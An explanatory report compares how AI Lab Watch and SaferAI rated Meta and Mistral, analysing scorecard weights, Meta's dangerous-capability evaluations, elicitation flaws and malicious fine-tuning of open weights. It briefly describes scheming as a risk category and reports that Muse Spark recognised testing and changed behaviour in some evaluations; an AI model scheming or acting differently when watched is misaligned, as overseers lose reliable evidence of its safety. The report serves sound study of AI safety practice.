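# AI Lab Watch and SaferAI ratings of open-weight AI developers

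## The two raters and the documents they read

AI Lab Watch and the SaferAI ratings are two independent scorecards of how AI companies manage catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or people losing control of an AI system. Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone from April 2024 to September 2025. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published its first ratings in October 2024 and a reworked edition in 2025. Neither can inspect a company, so both grade what companies choose to make public. Both gave low marks to Meta, the owner of Facebook, and SaferAI also gave a low mark to the French company Mistral. Meta and Mistral became known in AI for letting anyone download their models. Their low marks could reflect poor safety work, decent work that they didn't write up, or criteria that suit only companies that keep their models on their own servers.

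### What changes when a company publishes the weights

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers it learns in training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain, whether or not its code and data are public. A company that keeps the weights private runs the model on its own machines and sells access through a website or an API, which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers.

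Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, in August 2026. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* that it comes under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence with fewer restrictions than Meta placed on its older Llama models. The business news site Verdict reports that Meta measured the speed of a compressed version on MacBook laptops and on a single consumer graphics card. Someone running the model that way needs nothing further from Meta, and the company cannot see the prompts or close an abusive user's account. If a researcher finds next year that the model gives real help with a pathogen, Meta can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

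*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's own account of its ratings, lists safeguards that make the difference easy to see. Containment measures are the information security that stops thieves from taking the weights. Deployment measures limit misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring how customers use it. Assurance processes provide positive evidence that a model is safe when the other measures fall short.

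Much of that list no longer applies once a company publishes the weights, and containment no longer protects anything. A developer can ship a filter with the model, but users can leave it off, and nobody can monitor a model running on a user's laptop. Refusals remain in the downloaded model because training builds them into the weights, but further training can remove them. Retraining a released model to remove its refusals or add harmful abilities is called malicious fine-tuning, and it takes a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

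Stelling and colleagues observe that a model can become more dangerous after release without changing, because people build better software around it or find new ways to attack it, and that its safeguards then need updating. A company with a closed model can update them quickly. The developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate such changes before release, so its pre-release testing and its written account of that testing matter more than they would for a closed model. Open release also has a safety benefit, because outside researchers can study the model in depth without asking permission. Stein-Perlman says companies should give external safety researchers deep access.

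### Model cards, evaluation reports and safety frameworks

The two raters draw on three kinds of document, and much of the disagreement between their scores comes from which of them they count.

A model card, which some companies call a system card, is published with a model to describe it and report its test results. It covers one model at one point in time, and companies vary widely in how much they include.

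An evaluation report describes a company's dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It may be a chapter of the model card or a separate paper. The results depend partly on elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and repeated attempts to draw out a model's full ability. A model may fail a hacking exercise because it is bad at hacking, or because it had only one attempt and lacked the tools a real attacker would give it. A useful report therefore describes the tasks and the set-up, and explains what result would have worried the company. Open-weight models are harder to test because the ability that matters is whatever a determined user could get out of the model after retraining it. Testing the model only as shipped, with its refusals in place, can understate the danger.

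A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its present and future models. Most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on models acting autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, adds that companies typically state when and how often they will run evaluations, who will hold them to the policy, and how they will revise it.

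SaferAI expects a framework to begin with a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company says it will accept, stated as likelihood and severity of harm. Stelling and colleagues suggest expressing severity as economic damage for cyber risks and as number of deaths for chemical and biological risks. The company should then use the tolerance to set pairs of thresholds, one for the model's abilities and one for its safeguards. If a model's measured ability reaches its threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs, and if the company cannot get them there, it should stop developing or deploying the model until it can. For an open-weight model, this last step has to come before publication, because the company cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

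Outsiders can learn what a company intends from its framework, but they need a model card or an evaluation report to check whether it followed through. Stelling and colleagues note that Elon Musk's company xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

### The Seoul commitments

Many companies wrote their safety frameworks to meet the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"), which a group of AI companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The signatories promised, among other things, to publish a framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

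When *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* was published in September 2024, four companies had a framework and another 13 had signed up to produce one. Stelling and colleagues later counted twelve companies that had published one. Six signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published. All eight of these companies except Inflection are known for open-weight models, so any rating that covers only published frameworks will miss a large share of open-weight developers.

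Frameworks have since gained some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the AI Office.

### Who runs the ratings

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024, without funding or an organisation behind it. He had listed actions he thought AI companies should take for safety, then scored several companies on whether they took them. He initially hoped to attract public attention but soon conceded that he was not on track to do so.

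He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in 2025. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* announced the new version and a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which examined companies' dangerous-capability evaluations. He described the companion site's analysis as roughly the only one of its kind he knew of. The main scorecard covers much more than documents about particular models, including security, safety research and planning for more capable systems. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* he wrote that he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information and did not feel great about the numbers. In September 2025 he posted a notice that he was no longer maintaining the site and might return to it or hand it to someone else.

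SaferAI, founded by Siméon Campos, is a larger operation with paid staff. Its funding came mainly from the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to the TIME article *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024). Campos told TIME that the ratings were meant "to fill a hole" while governments made no such assessments. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected researchers in the field, endorsed the ratings.

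Siméon Campos was still chief executive in July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) quoted him on the second edition. The OECD's AI site now lists him as founder and board member, and Henry Papadatos, who led work on the ratings, as managing director. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its safety framework and then graded it, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote.

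### Which companies they graded

For its first edition, SaferAI read everything a company had made public, including model cards and research papers. In 2025 it narrowed the evidence to safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons. First, a framework is a standing commitment, while a paper may describe something the company did only once. For example, Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended attempts to find flaws in its models, but an outsider cannot tell whether it continued the practice. Second, large companies publish more, which could bias the scores in their favour. Third, model cards vary so much, even within one company, that they are difficult to grade consistently.

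These are fair reasons for a comparison of company policies, but a framework-only score leaves out what a company found when it tested a particular model before releasing it. For an open-weight release, that is arguably the most important evidence. The score also leaves out any company without a framework.

| Edition | Evidence | Companies graded | Meta | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024 | All public documents | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | Yes | Yes |
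| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Public information of any kind | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Yes | No |
| SaferAI, 2025 | Safety frameworks only | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | Yes | No |

The AI Lab Watch row uses the scorecard as it stood on 20 July (Stein-Perlman, 2025), about two months before Stein-Perlman stopped work on it. The table has only one grade for Mistral, from the oldest edition (October 2024), while Meta has a grade in every row.

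SaferAI remains active in 2026. It was among the civil-society reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and in September its staff and outside researchers published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which examines how to estimate AI risks quantitatively but gives no new grades. Stelling and colleagues updated their paper in 2026 to mention that Anthropic had replaced its framework in February, but they did not change the scores because the assessment period had closed. SaferAI's website now links to the ratings under the label "Tracker", and the scores there may have changed since the paper.

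A third rater, the California nonprofit Future of Life Institute, has graded both companies more recently. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) placed Meta fourth and Mistral last.

### How open the companies are now

The term "open-weight" describes a model more accurately than a company. Mistral has published the weights of many models but sold access to others only through an API. OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed but have each released smaller open-weight ones.

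Meta has changed its approach to open weights twice in 2026. Its Llama models had made it the leading American champion of open weights, but in April it released Muse Spark as a closed model. *Life After Llama*, a commentary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the move a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. On 10 August Meta announced that it would focus on open-weight models again. It released Muse Glimmer, trained partly on Muse Spark's outputs, and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay of more than 6,000 words contrasting the company's philosophy with that of OpenAI and Anthropic.

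All of Meta's grades in the table predate these changes, and the policy behind them may also have changed. SaferAI graded Meta's Frontier AI Framework, but according to Verdict, Meta says it evaluated Muse Glimmer under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and assessed the model for open-weight release "across all relevant categories".

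## Meta's score on AI Lab Watch and the complaint that it penalised open weights

In mid-July 2025, Meta scored 5% overall on AI Lab Watch. It ranked fourth of seven companies, behind Anthropic (27%), Google DeepMind (21%) and OpenAI (17%) and ahead of xAI and Microsoft (3% each) and DeepSeek (1%). When the site launched in 2024, critics complained that its criteria penalised companies for releasing weights. If they still did in 2025, Meta's 5% would be poor evidence about its safety work. Stein-Perlman published enough of the scoring for readers to check whether they did.

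### How the scorecard worked

Stein-Perlman's criteria were actions he wanted companies to take. He grouped them into seven categories and used public evidence to give each company a percentage in every category. A company's overall score was the weighted average of these percentages. Visitors could click on any cell to read the details behind it.

Each criterion's weight reflects both how much it currently matters for safety and how much an outsider can learn from it. A vital precaution may therefore get a modest weight if nobody outside the company can observe it. Stein-Perlman called the weights and the marks on particular criteria largely judgment calls, and told readers, "I endorse the words more than the numbers".

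Risk assessment has the largest weight. It covers dangerous-capability evaluations, preparations for checking whether a model will act well when the stakes are high, and uplift experiments, which measure how much a model's help improves people's performance at a harmful task. The next largest category concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while subverting safety measures to gain power. Companies earn marks by preparing to prevent scheming, or to catch it and use possibly scheming models safely, especially inside the company. The safety research category rewards publishing work on extreme risks and helping outside researchers with mentoring and deep access to models.

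Misuse prevention covers models a company offers through an API. Extreme security means being ready to protect weights and code from the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Under risk information sharing, companies should disclose incidents, risks and capabilities, but withhold some research on making models more capable. Planning covers what a company would do if dangerous capabilities arrived soon and safety turned out to be hard.

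| Category | Weight | Meta | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 1% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 2% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 28% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 0% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
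| Risk information sharing | 8% | 0% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 0% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 5% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 1% |

### Where Meta's 5% came from

Meta scored above zero in only three categories. Multiplying each mark by its weight gives:

(0.27 × 1) + (0.21 × 2) + (0.14 × 28) = 0.27 + 0.42 + 3.92 = 4.61

Meta scored 4.61 points, which the site rounded to 5%. Safety research supplied 3.92 of those points, or 85%. Some of that could be credit for open weights, since a researcher who downloads a model has very deep access to it. But DeepSeek also publishes weights and got only 8% in this category, so most of Meta's 28% probably came from its published research.

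DeepMind scored 16.4 points higher than Meta. Risk assessment accounts for 7.6 of those points, and safety research, Meta's best category, accounts for another 3.9. Misuse prevention and extreme security together account for only 1.1.

Meta's 1% for risk assessment lowered its overall score the most. Open release doesn't explain that mark, because a company can test a model for dangerous capabilities and publish the results whether or not it releases the weights. Meta had published some such tests, but Stein-Perlman thought they were too weak to support its conclusions. A later snapshot of the scorecard shows Meta at 6% for risk assessment, which would bring its overall score to about 6% if the other marks and the weightings were unchanged.

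### The 2024 complaint

The argument about open weights began with the original scorecard, which had different categories, including one called "deployment". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, posted a long critique soon after the launch. He had expected from the name that the category would cover things like filters on a model's outputs, but it seemed to penalise companies for releasing weights, which he described as "not clearly bad right now". He wrote that the label should make this clear if it was the category's main purpose.

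Hendrycks also disputed the site's claim that Meta released all of its weights. Meta had held back many image and video models because of the danger of deepfakes. Zuckerberg had said that the company would consider the risks people were observing and what it could mitigate before deciding whether to open a model. In a submission to the US government that March, Meta (2024) likewise said that it had at times not released tools it judged too risky.

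Zuckerberg's remark is good evidence that Meta weighed costs and benefits case by case, but weaker evidence that it had a limit. In its deployment category, AI Lab Watch gave credit to a company that could name a specific risk-assessment result that would make it stop releasing weights, and Zuckerberg named none.

The site had also said that labs outside the leading group published basically no alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. Hendrycks replied that Meta had published dozens of papers under that heading. He compared them to work like Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written set of principles, though he considered such work general capabilities research. He thought Meta's staff were doing a good job on weapons risks, cybersecurity and robustness to attack, and linked to two papers from the previous month. One was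 CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests whose conclusions Stein-Perlman later rejected.

His broadest criticism was that the scorecard focused on rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control, and gave too little attention to biological weapons. He noted that a company got twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight as for red teaming. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, while red teaming involves testers trying to make a model misbehave. He argued that outsiders could actually assess red teaming. He concluded that the project was too quirky to put social pressure on companies.

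Hendrycks also thought the security scores seemed to be in the wrong order, because large technology companies have far more experience of protecting assets than start-ups do. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the impression that Google's security was better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but said security quality was hard to assess with objective criteria and public information. DeepMind had the highest security mark in the 2025 scorecard, at 5%.

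Another commenter first thought that Hendrycks was wrong about open weights, then looked at the criteria and called the problem a bug. The category's opening text allowed for a company to release weights under a sound risk policy, but the criteria below it called for specific countermeasures, such as verifying customers' identities and acting against rule-breakers. Developers can't impose these on people who have downloaded a model. The commenter added that such measures weren't worthwhile for the models of the time, which posed little risk, and that Meta's recent release of Llama 3 70B was probably good as long as it was part of a good overall policy.

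The commenter proposed giving credit for a credible plan to introduce countermeasures once models became powerful. Stein-Perlman agreed that the category was flawed, and admitted that his site contradicted the principle by stating in places that the criteria required keeping weights private. But he called the matter "currently moot" because he did not think fixing it would change any lab's score. He suggested that a better criterion would accept either customer checks or proof that a company was ready to introduce them at a stated threshold, provided the threshold wasn't too high. The commenter saw a problem with this too, because companies might earn points just for saying they would do something.

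### Testing the reply on the 2025 scores

Stein-Perlman's reply was about the 2024 scorecard, and he dropped the deployment category when he rebuilt the scorecard in 2025. The closest replacement, misuse prevention, is about being prepared "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm", which is close to what the commenter wanted, but it covers only models offered through an API. The extreme security category also suits open releases poorly, though it still matters for models that a company keeps closed, such as Meta's Muse Spark.

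Together these two categories make up 24% of the total weight. Removing them and scaling the other five to 100% gives the scores below. AI Lab Watch did not calculate these scores, and they are approximate because they are based on its rounded marks.

| Company | Published score | Score without misuse prevention and extreme security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 34% |
| DeepMind | 21% | 26% |
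| OpenAI | 17% | 22% |
| Meta | 5% | 6% |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 2% |

Meta gains about one and a half points and stays in fourth place, but falls further behind the three leaders. This is because no company did well in the two categories. The best marks were Anthropic's 12% for misuse prevention and DeepMind's 5% for extreme security, so Meta's zeros did little to lower its score relative to its rivals'. If Meta had matched the best mark in each, its overall score would have been 6.7%. Full marks in both would have raised it to about 29%, above Anthropic, but would have credited Meta with preventing misuse that it has no means to prevent.

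The same method can be applied to Hendrycks's complaint about rogue AI. Scheming prevention is the category most clearly about losing control of AI, and Meta scored 2% there, the same as OpenAI and one point below Anthropic. Without that category, Meta would again score about 5%, while Anthropic would rise to 34% and DeepMind to 24%. The heavy weight on scheming lowered the three leaders' scores and narrowed their lead over Meta.

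The 2025 numbers support Stein-Perlman's reply, at least for the ranking. The complaint was accurate about how the criteria treated open release, but that treatment explains very little of Meta's low score.

Whether a scorecard should penalise open release depends on how dangerous the models are. Hendrycks was writing about the models of early 2024. In 2025 Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* that the leading companies had changed their position within a few months. They had previously said that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists create biological weapons. To prevent this, the companies had to block misuse through the API and stop extremists from getting the weights.

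A company that published the weights of an equally capable model would give up both protections. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, took up this problem after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. A zero for misuse prevention fairly describes the protection that remains after a model at that level is released, but it is harsh for a much weaker model, which may need no such protection. Stein-Perlman himself said in 2024 that the deployment criteria mostly didn't work for companies behind the frontier.

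### How people received the scorecard

Most of the early comments were friendly. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about AI risk, Ben West wrote that people had talked about such a site for a while but nobody had been willing to go through the pain of making one. Another supporter hoped it would make debates about the companies better informed. This commenter wrote that people worried about AI are often accused of favouring Anthropic for social reasons, and that many of them cannot explain in any depth how it differs from OpenAI.

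Others wanted a simpler version that would spread more widely. Stein-Perlman answered that a scorecard designed to attract attention would need criteria that more people agreed with and that focused less on existential risk. It would also need the backing of recognised experts and a credible organisation. He expected someone else to make one soon. One reader pointed out that SaferAI had planned to launch its own ratings that April but had not yet published anything.

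People still disagreed about the percentages after the 2025 rebuild. In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site had so many numbers if its author did not feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. Oliver Habryka, who had helped with the design, found them useful for showing readers where to look in what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. Another reader, Anders Lindström, asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean.

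The scorecard has no pass mark. A supporter of the 2024 version urged people to read the scores as comparisons between companies, warning that "a lab can score in 1st place and still produce a catastrophe". Meta's 5% means that Stein-Perlman found public evidence for very few of the actions on his list, and far fewer than at the three leading companies. It is not an estimate of how likely Meta's models are to cause harm.

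Comparisons between companies also depend on the criteria. In July 2025, the month of the AI Lab Watch scores above, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gave Meta 33% for how its safety framework identified risks, ahead of Anthropic's 28%. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's summer 2026 index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+.

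## What Stein-Perlman found missing from Meta's evaluation reports

Stein-Perlman had been criticising Meta's safety testing for some time before he gave the company 1% for risk assessment in July 2025. His main example was a set of hacking tests from 2024, which he thought Meta had run badly and then misread. When Llama 4 came out in April 2025, he complained that Meta had published no results at all. He thought the report that followed in September was better, although its argument depended on how dangerous other open-weight models already were.

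### The hacking tests of 2024

CyberSecEval 2, which Meta released in early 2024, included tests of whether language models could find and exploit memory errors in software. None of the models did well. Meta concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard. In these tests, a model received a program's source code and had to reply immediately with an input that would make the program misbehave. It couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. Human researchers find vulnerabilities by forming a guess, testing it and trying again.

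Glazunov and Brand first repeated the tests with Meta's prompt and got similarly low scores. They then used their own system, Naptime, which let a model reason at length and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. The model could make several independent attempts, and software checked whether each one worked. The table shows average scores on the buffer overflow tests, in which the model tries to make a program write more data than its reserved memory can hold. A score of 1 means the model passed every test.

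| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 in Meta's paper, so this is the rise from 5% to 100% that Stein-Perlman often cites. Extra attempts explain only a small part of it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 in 20 attempts with Meta's prompt, and 0.71 in a single attempt with Naptime.

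The improvement was smaller on a second group of tests, where the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. The top score rose from 0.24 in Meta's paper to 0.76, but Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the programs had an easy, unintended way to crash. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 with Meta's prompt, given 20 attempts each.

The re-run did not include Meta's Llama models, but Meta had drawn its conclusion about language models in general, so the results for GPT-4 Turbo were enough to undermine it. GPT-4 Turbo could pass every buffer overflow test, yet it scored close to zero under Meta's set-up. A low score under that set-up therefore did not show that a model lacked the ability.

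The re-run didn't show that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, either. Every test program contained a bug, and the model always reached it in the same way, whereas much of the work in real security research is finding the right place to look in a large system. Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed to improve substantially before they could make a meaningful difference to a security researcher's daily work. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) accepted that the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but wrote that Meta's reasoning was "totally wrong".

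Meta later published CyberSecEval 3 and acknowledged the lack of step-by-step reasoning and tools as a limitation. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta kept the same method anyway, so the new scores still revealed little about what the models could do.

### Llama 4

Stein-Perlman found no dangerous-capability results in the Llama 4 model card. Meta also did not state there what its tests implied about the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Outsiders therefore had nothing to check, whereas Project Zero could find the flaw in CyberSecEval 2 because Meta had published the tests and the scores.

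Five months later, Meta published some figures for Llama 4 Maverick as a comparison in its report on another model. Maverick scored 27% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, where human experts scored 22%, and 39% on a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, where experts scored 31%. The margins of error are wide, and a model that does well on such questions may not be able to help someone make a weapon. Still, a company releasing a model that performs at expert level on these tests should explain why it considers the release safe.

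### The Code World Model report

In September 2025 Meta released the weights of Code World Model (CWM), a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Stein-Perlman called the accompanying *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025) the best evaluation report Meta had published, though he thought its tests were mediocre.

Song and colleagues ran the same tests on CWM and three open-weight models that were already available: Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They found that CWM performed at or below the level of the others. Releasing CWM would therefore add little risk, because anyone planning an attack could already download a model at least as useful.

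This argument doesn't require Meta to show that CWM is harmless, which its tests could not have done. Meta's safety framework includes a scenario in which an AI system breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish, but Song and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the models in a realistic corporate network.

Song and colleagues elicited the models' abilities much better than CyberSecEval 2 did. The models could reason before answering, use a command line and Python, and make ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each hacking challenge. The researchers also tried a range of instructions and reported the best results. But they provided only basic tools, and warned that their results might therefore understate what the models could do.

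CWM and Qwen3-Coder each solved 10 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a set of problems from professional hacking competitions. gpt-oss-120b solved 11 and Maverick solved 7. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines, even though the testers described the vulnerabilities and supplied the answer to any step a model failed. gpt-oss-120b scored well above CWM on most of the biology tests.

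CWM beat some of the other models on some tests. For example, it solved more Cybench challenges than Maverick and was better than both Maverick and Qwen3-Coder at spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols. These results do not weaken the argument, because an attacker would choose the strongest model available, and gpt-oss-120b did better than CWM on both tests.

The comparison depends on drawing out each model's abilities equally well. The Naptime results show that giving every model the same set-up isn't enough. With Meta's prompt and one attempt, all four models scored between 0.00 and 0.02. With better tools and more attempts, two were nearly perfect and two scored below 0.3. The hacking scores in the CWM report are also low and close together, so better tools and more attempts could reveal a similar difference. The biology comparison is more reliable because the gaps between scores are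 wider.

Song and colleagues noticed that on some hacking challenges, gpt-oss-120b gave general advice on how to solve the problem but did not carry it out, possibly because of its safety training. Otherwise it might have scored higher, which would have made CWM look weaker by comparison and strengthened their case.

A larger problem is that the argument takes earlier releases as given. If a company releases a dangerous model by mistake, the next company can cite it to justify releasing another. Meta's comparison included its own Llama 4 Maverick, which it had released without publishing the evidence outsiders needed to judge whether the release was safe.

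### Malicious fine-tuning

Stein-Perlman objected most strongly to the decision not to test malicious fine-tuning. Song and colleagues said they had assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Stein-Perlman replied that the user wouldn't need to be one, because one skilled person could remove the refusals or train the model on dangerous tasks, then publish the altered weights for everyone else.

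OpenAI had already shown that a developer could run such a test before release. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025), published seven weeks before Meta's report, describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. OpenAI trained one version, which could browse the web, on tasks related to creating biological threats, and another on hacking challenges. The retrained models performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" level for biological risk.

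Song and colleagues cited this work and said they intended to try the approach. A copy of their report dated May 2026 still describes it as a plan.

Stein-Perlman conceded that the omission might not change Meta's conclusion. He thought models generally did not refuse the kinds of questions Meta asked, so removing refusals might make little difference to the scores. That seems right for the biology tests, where refusals were rare, but less so for hacking, given how gpt-oss-120b behaved. He also conceded that training CWM on dangerous tasks might not matter, since people could train existing open-weight models the same way. That argument holds only if those models would gain at least as much from the training as CWM would, which Meta did not test.

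Meta also withheld some results. Song and colleagues tested whether CWM sought power or resisted correction and said they had found nothing concerning, but they left out the figures because they considered the research too immature to interpret.

### The same faults at other companies

Stein-Perlman's June 2025 post on evaluation reports was mostly about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which published many more results than Meta but usually didn't explain why those results meant their models were safe.

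OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain how it knew they could not do so already. DeepMind reported scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant.

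He found weak elicitation at these companies too. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a set of AI research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the previous version. DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

In the replies to the post, one reader agreed that companies were underestimating their models' hacking abilities. This reader claimed to be disclosing previously unknown vulnerabilities that Sonnet 4 had found, and said anyone who couldn't get the model to do this had a "skill issue". Another defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that high test scores overstate a model's usefulness in practice because the tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job. But the same reader could not understand why Anthropic thought one of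 its new models might be dangerous and the other was not. A third asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation.

Stein-Perlman was unsure how much any of this mattered. In a comment headed "So what?", he wrote that he didn't expect evaluation results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or their decisions about training and release. He took up the subject because companies made evaluations a crucial part of their safety plans but carried them out badly.

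### What Meta published in 2026

By Meta's own account, evaluations did affect the safeguards for its next major model, Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (Meta, 2026), published in April, is more than 150 pages long. Before adding safeguards, Meta judged that the model was likely to reach the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect persistent misuse, and concluded that with these measures the remaining risk was acceptable.

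For Muse Spark, Meta provided what had been missing for Llama 4. It published results for each type of catastrophic risk, compared them with those of rival models and gave refusal rates for the hacking tests. It also included an awkward finding from the outside evaluator Apollo Research that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta's follow-up found that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities.

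Muse Spark was a closed model, though, and Meta could monitor how people used it. Meta published much less about Muse Glimmer, the open-weight model it released in August. In the model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces, Meta said that its framework did not apply because the model was not powerful enough, but that it had assessed the risks anyway "as a matter of prudence".

Meta gave no hacking results for Muse Glimmer in the card. It inferred a rating of "moderate or lower" because the model was broadly weaker than Muse Spark, which had the same rating. Muse Spark got that rating mainly because its hacking abilities fell well short of the scenarios in Meta's framework, but Meta also gave weight to the model's refusals and the monitoring of its users, and it cannot monitor Muse Glimmer's users.

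For biology, Meta again compared the model with other open-weight models. It concluded that Muse Glimmer was about as capable as others of its size and weaker than larger ones, and so was unlikely to enable new threats. The table compares its scores with those of CWM, a model of similar size. The strongest comparison model was gpt-oss-120b in 2025 and Kimi K3, a larger Chinese model, in 2026. The human scores come from the 2025 report, and the set-ups may have differed between the two years.

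| Test | Human experts | CWM, 2025 | Strongest rival, 2025 | Muse Glimmer, 2026 | Strongest rival, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 33% | 47% | 42% | 59% |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 31% | 48% | 52% | 60% |
| Virology | 22% | 24% | 41% | 37% | 48% |

In 2025 Meta's model performed about as well as human experts on these tests, and in 2026 its model performed well above them. Meta reached much the same conclusion both times because rival models had improved too. On the human pathogens test, Muse Glimmer scored slightly higher than the strongest rival from 2025, although the difference is within the margin of error. A developer that compares its models only with models that are already available can keep releasing more capable ones without deciding how much capability would be too much.

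Meta's figures suggest that existing open-weight models may be dangerous. For the Muse Spark report, Meta tested how well models could help attackers overcome obstacles that would normally stop them. One open-weight model, which Meta did not name, scored 56% on the biological part against Muse Spark's 50%, and the two tied at 92% on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led on chemical threats, 67% to 53%. Meta thought Muse Spark needed safeguards against misuse, so showing that a model is no more dangerous than existing open-weight models may no longer be good evidence that it is safe to release.

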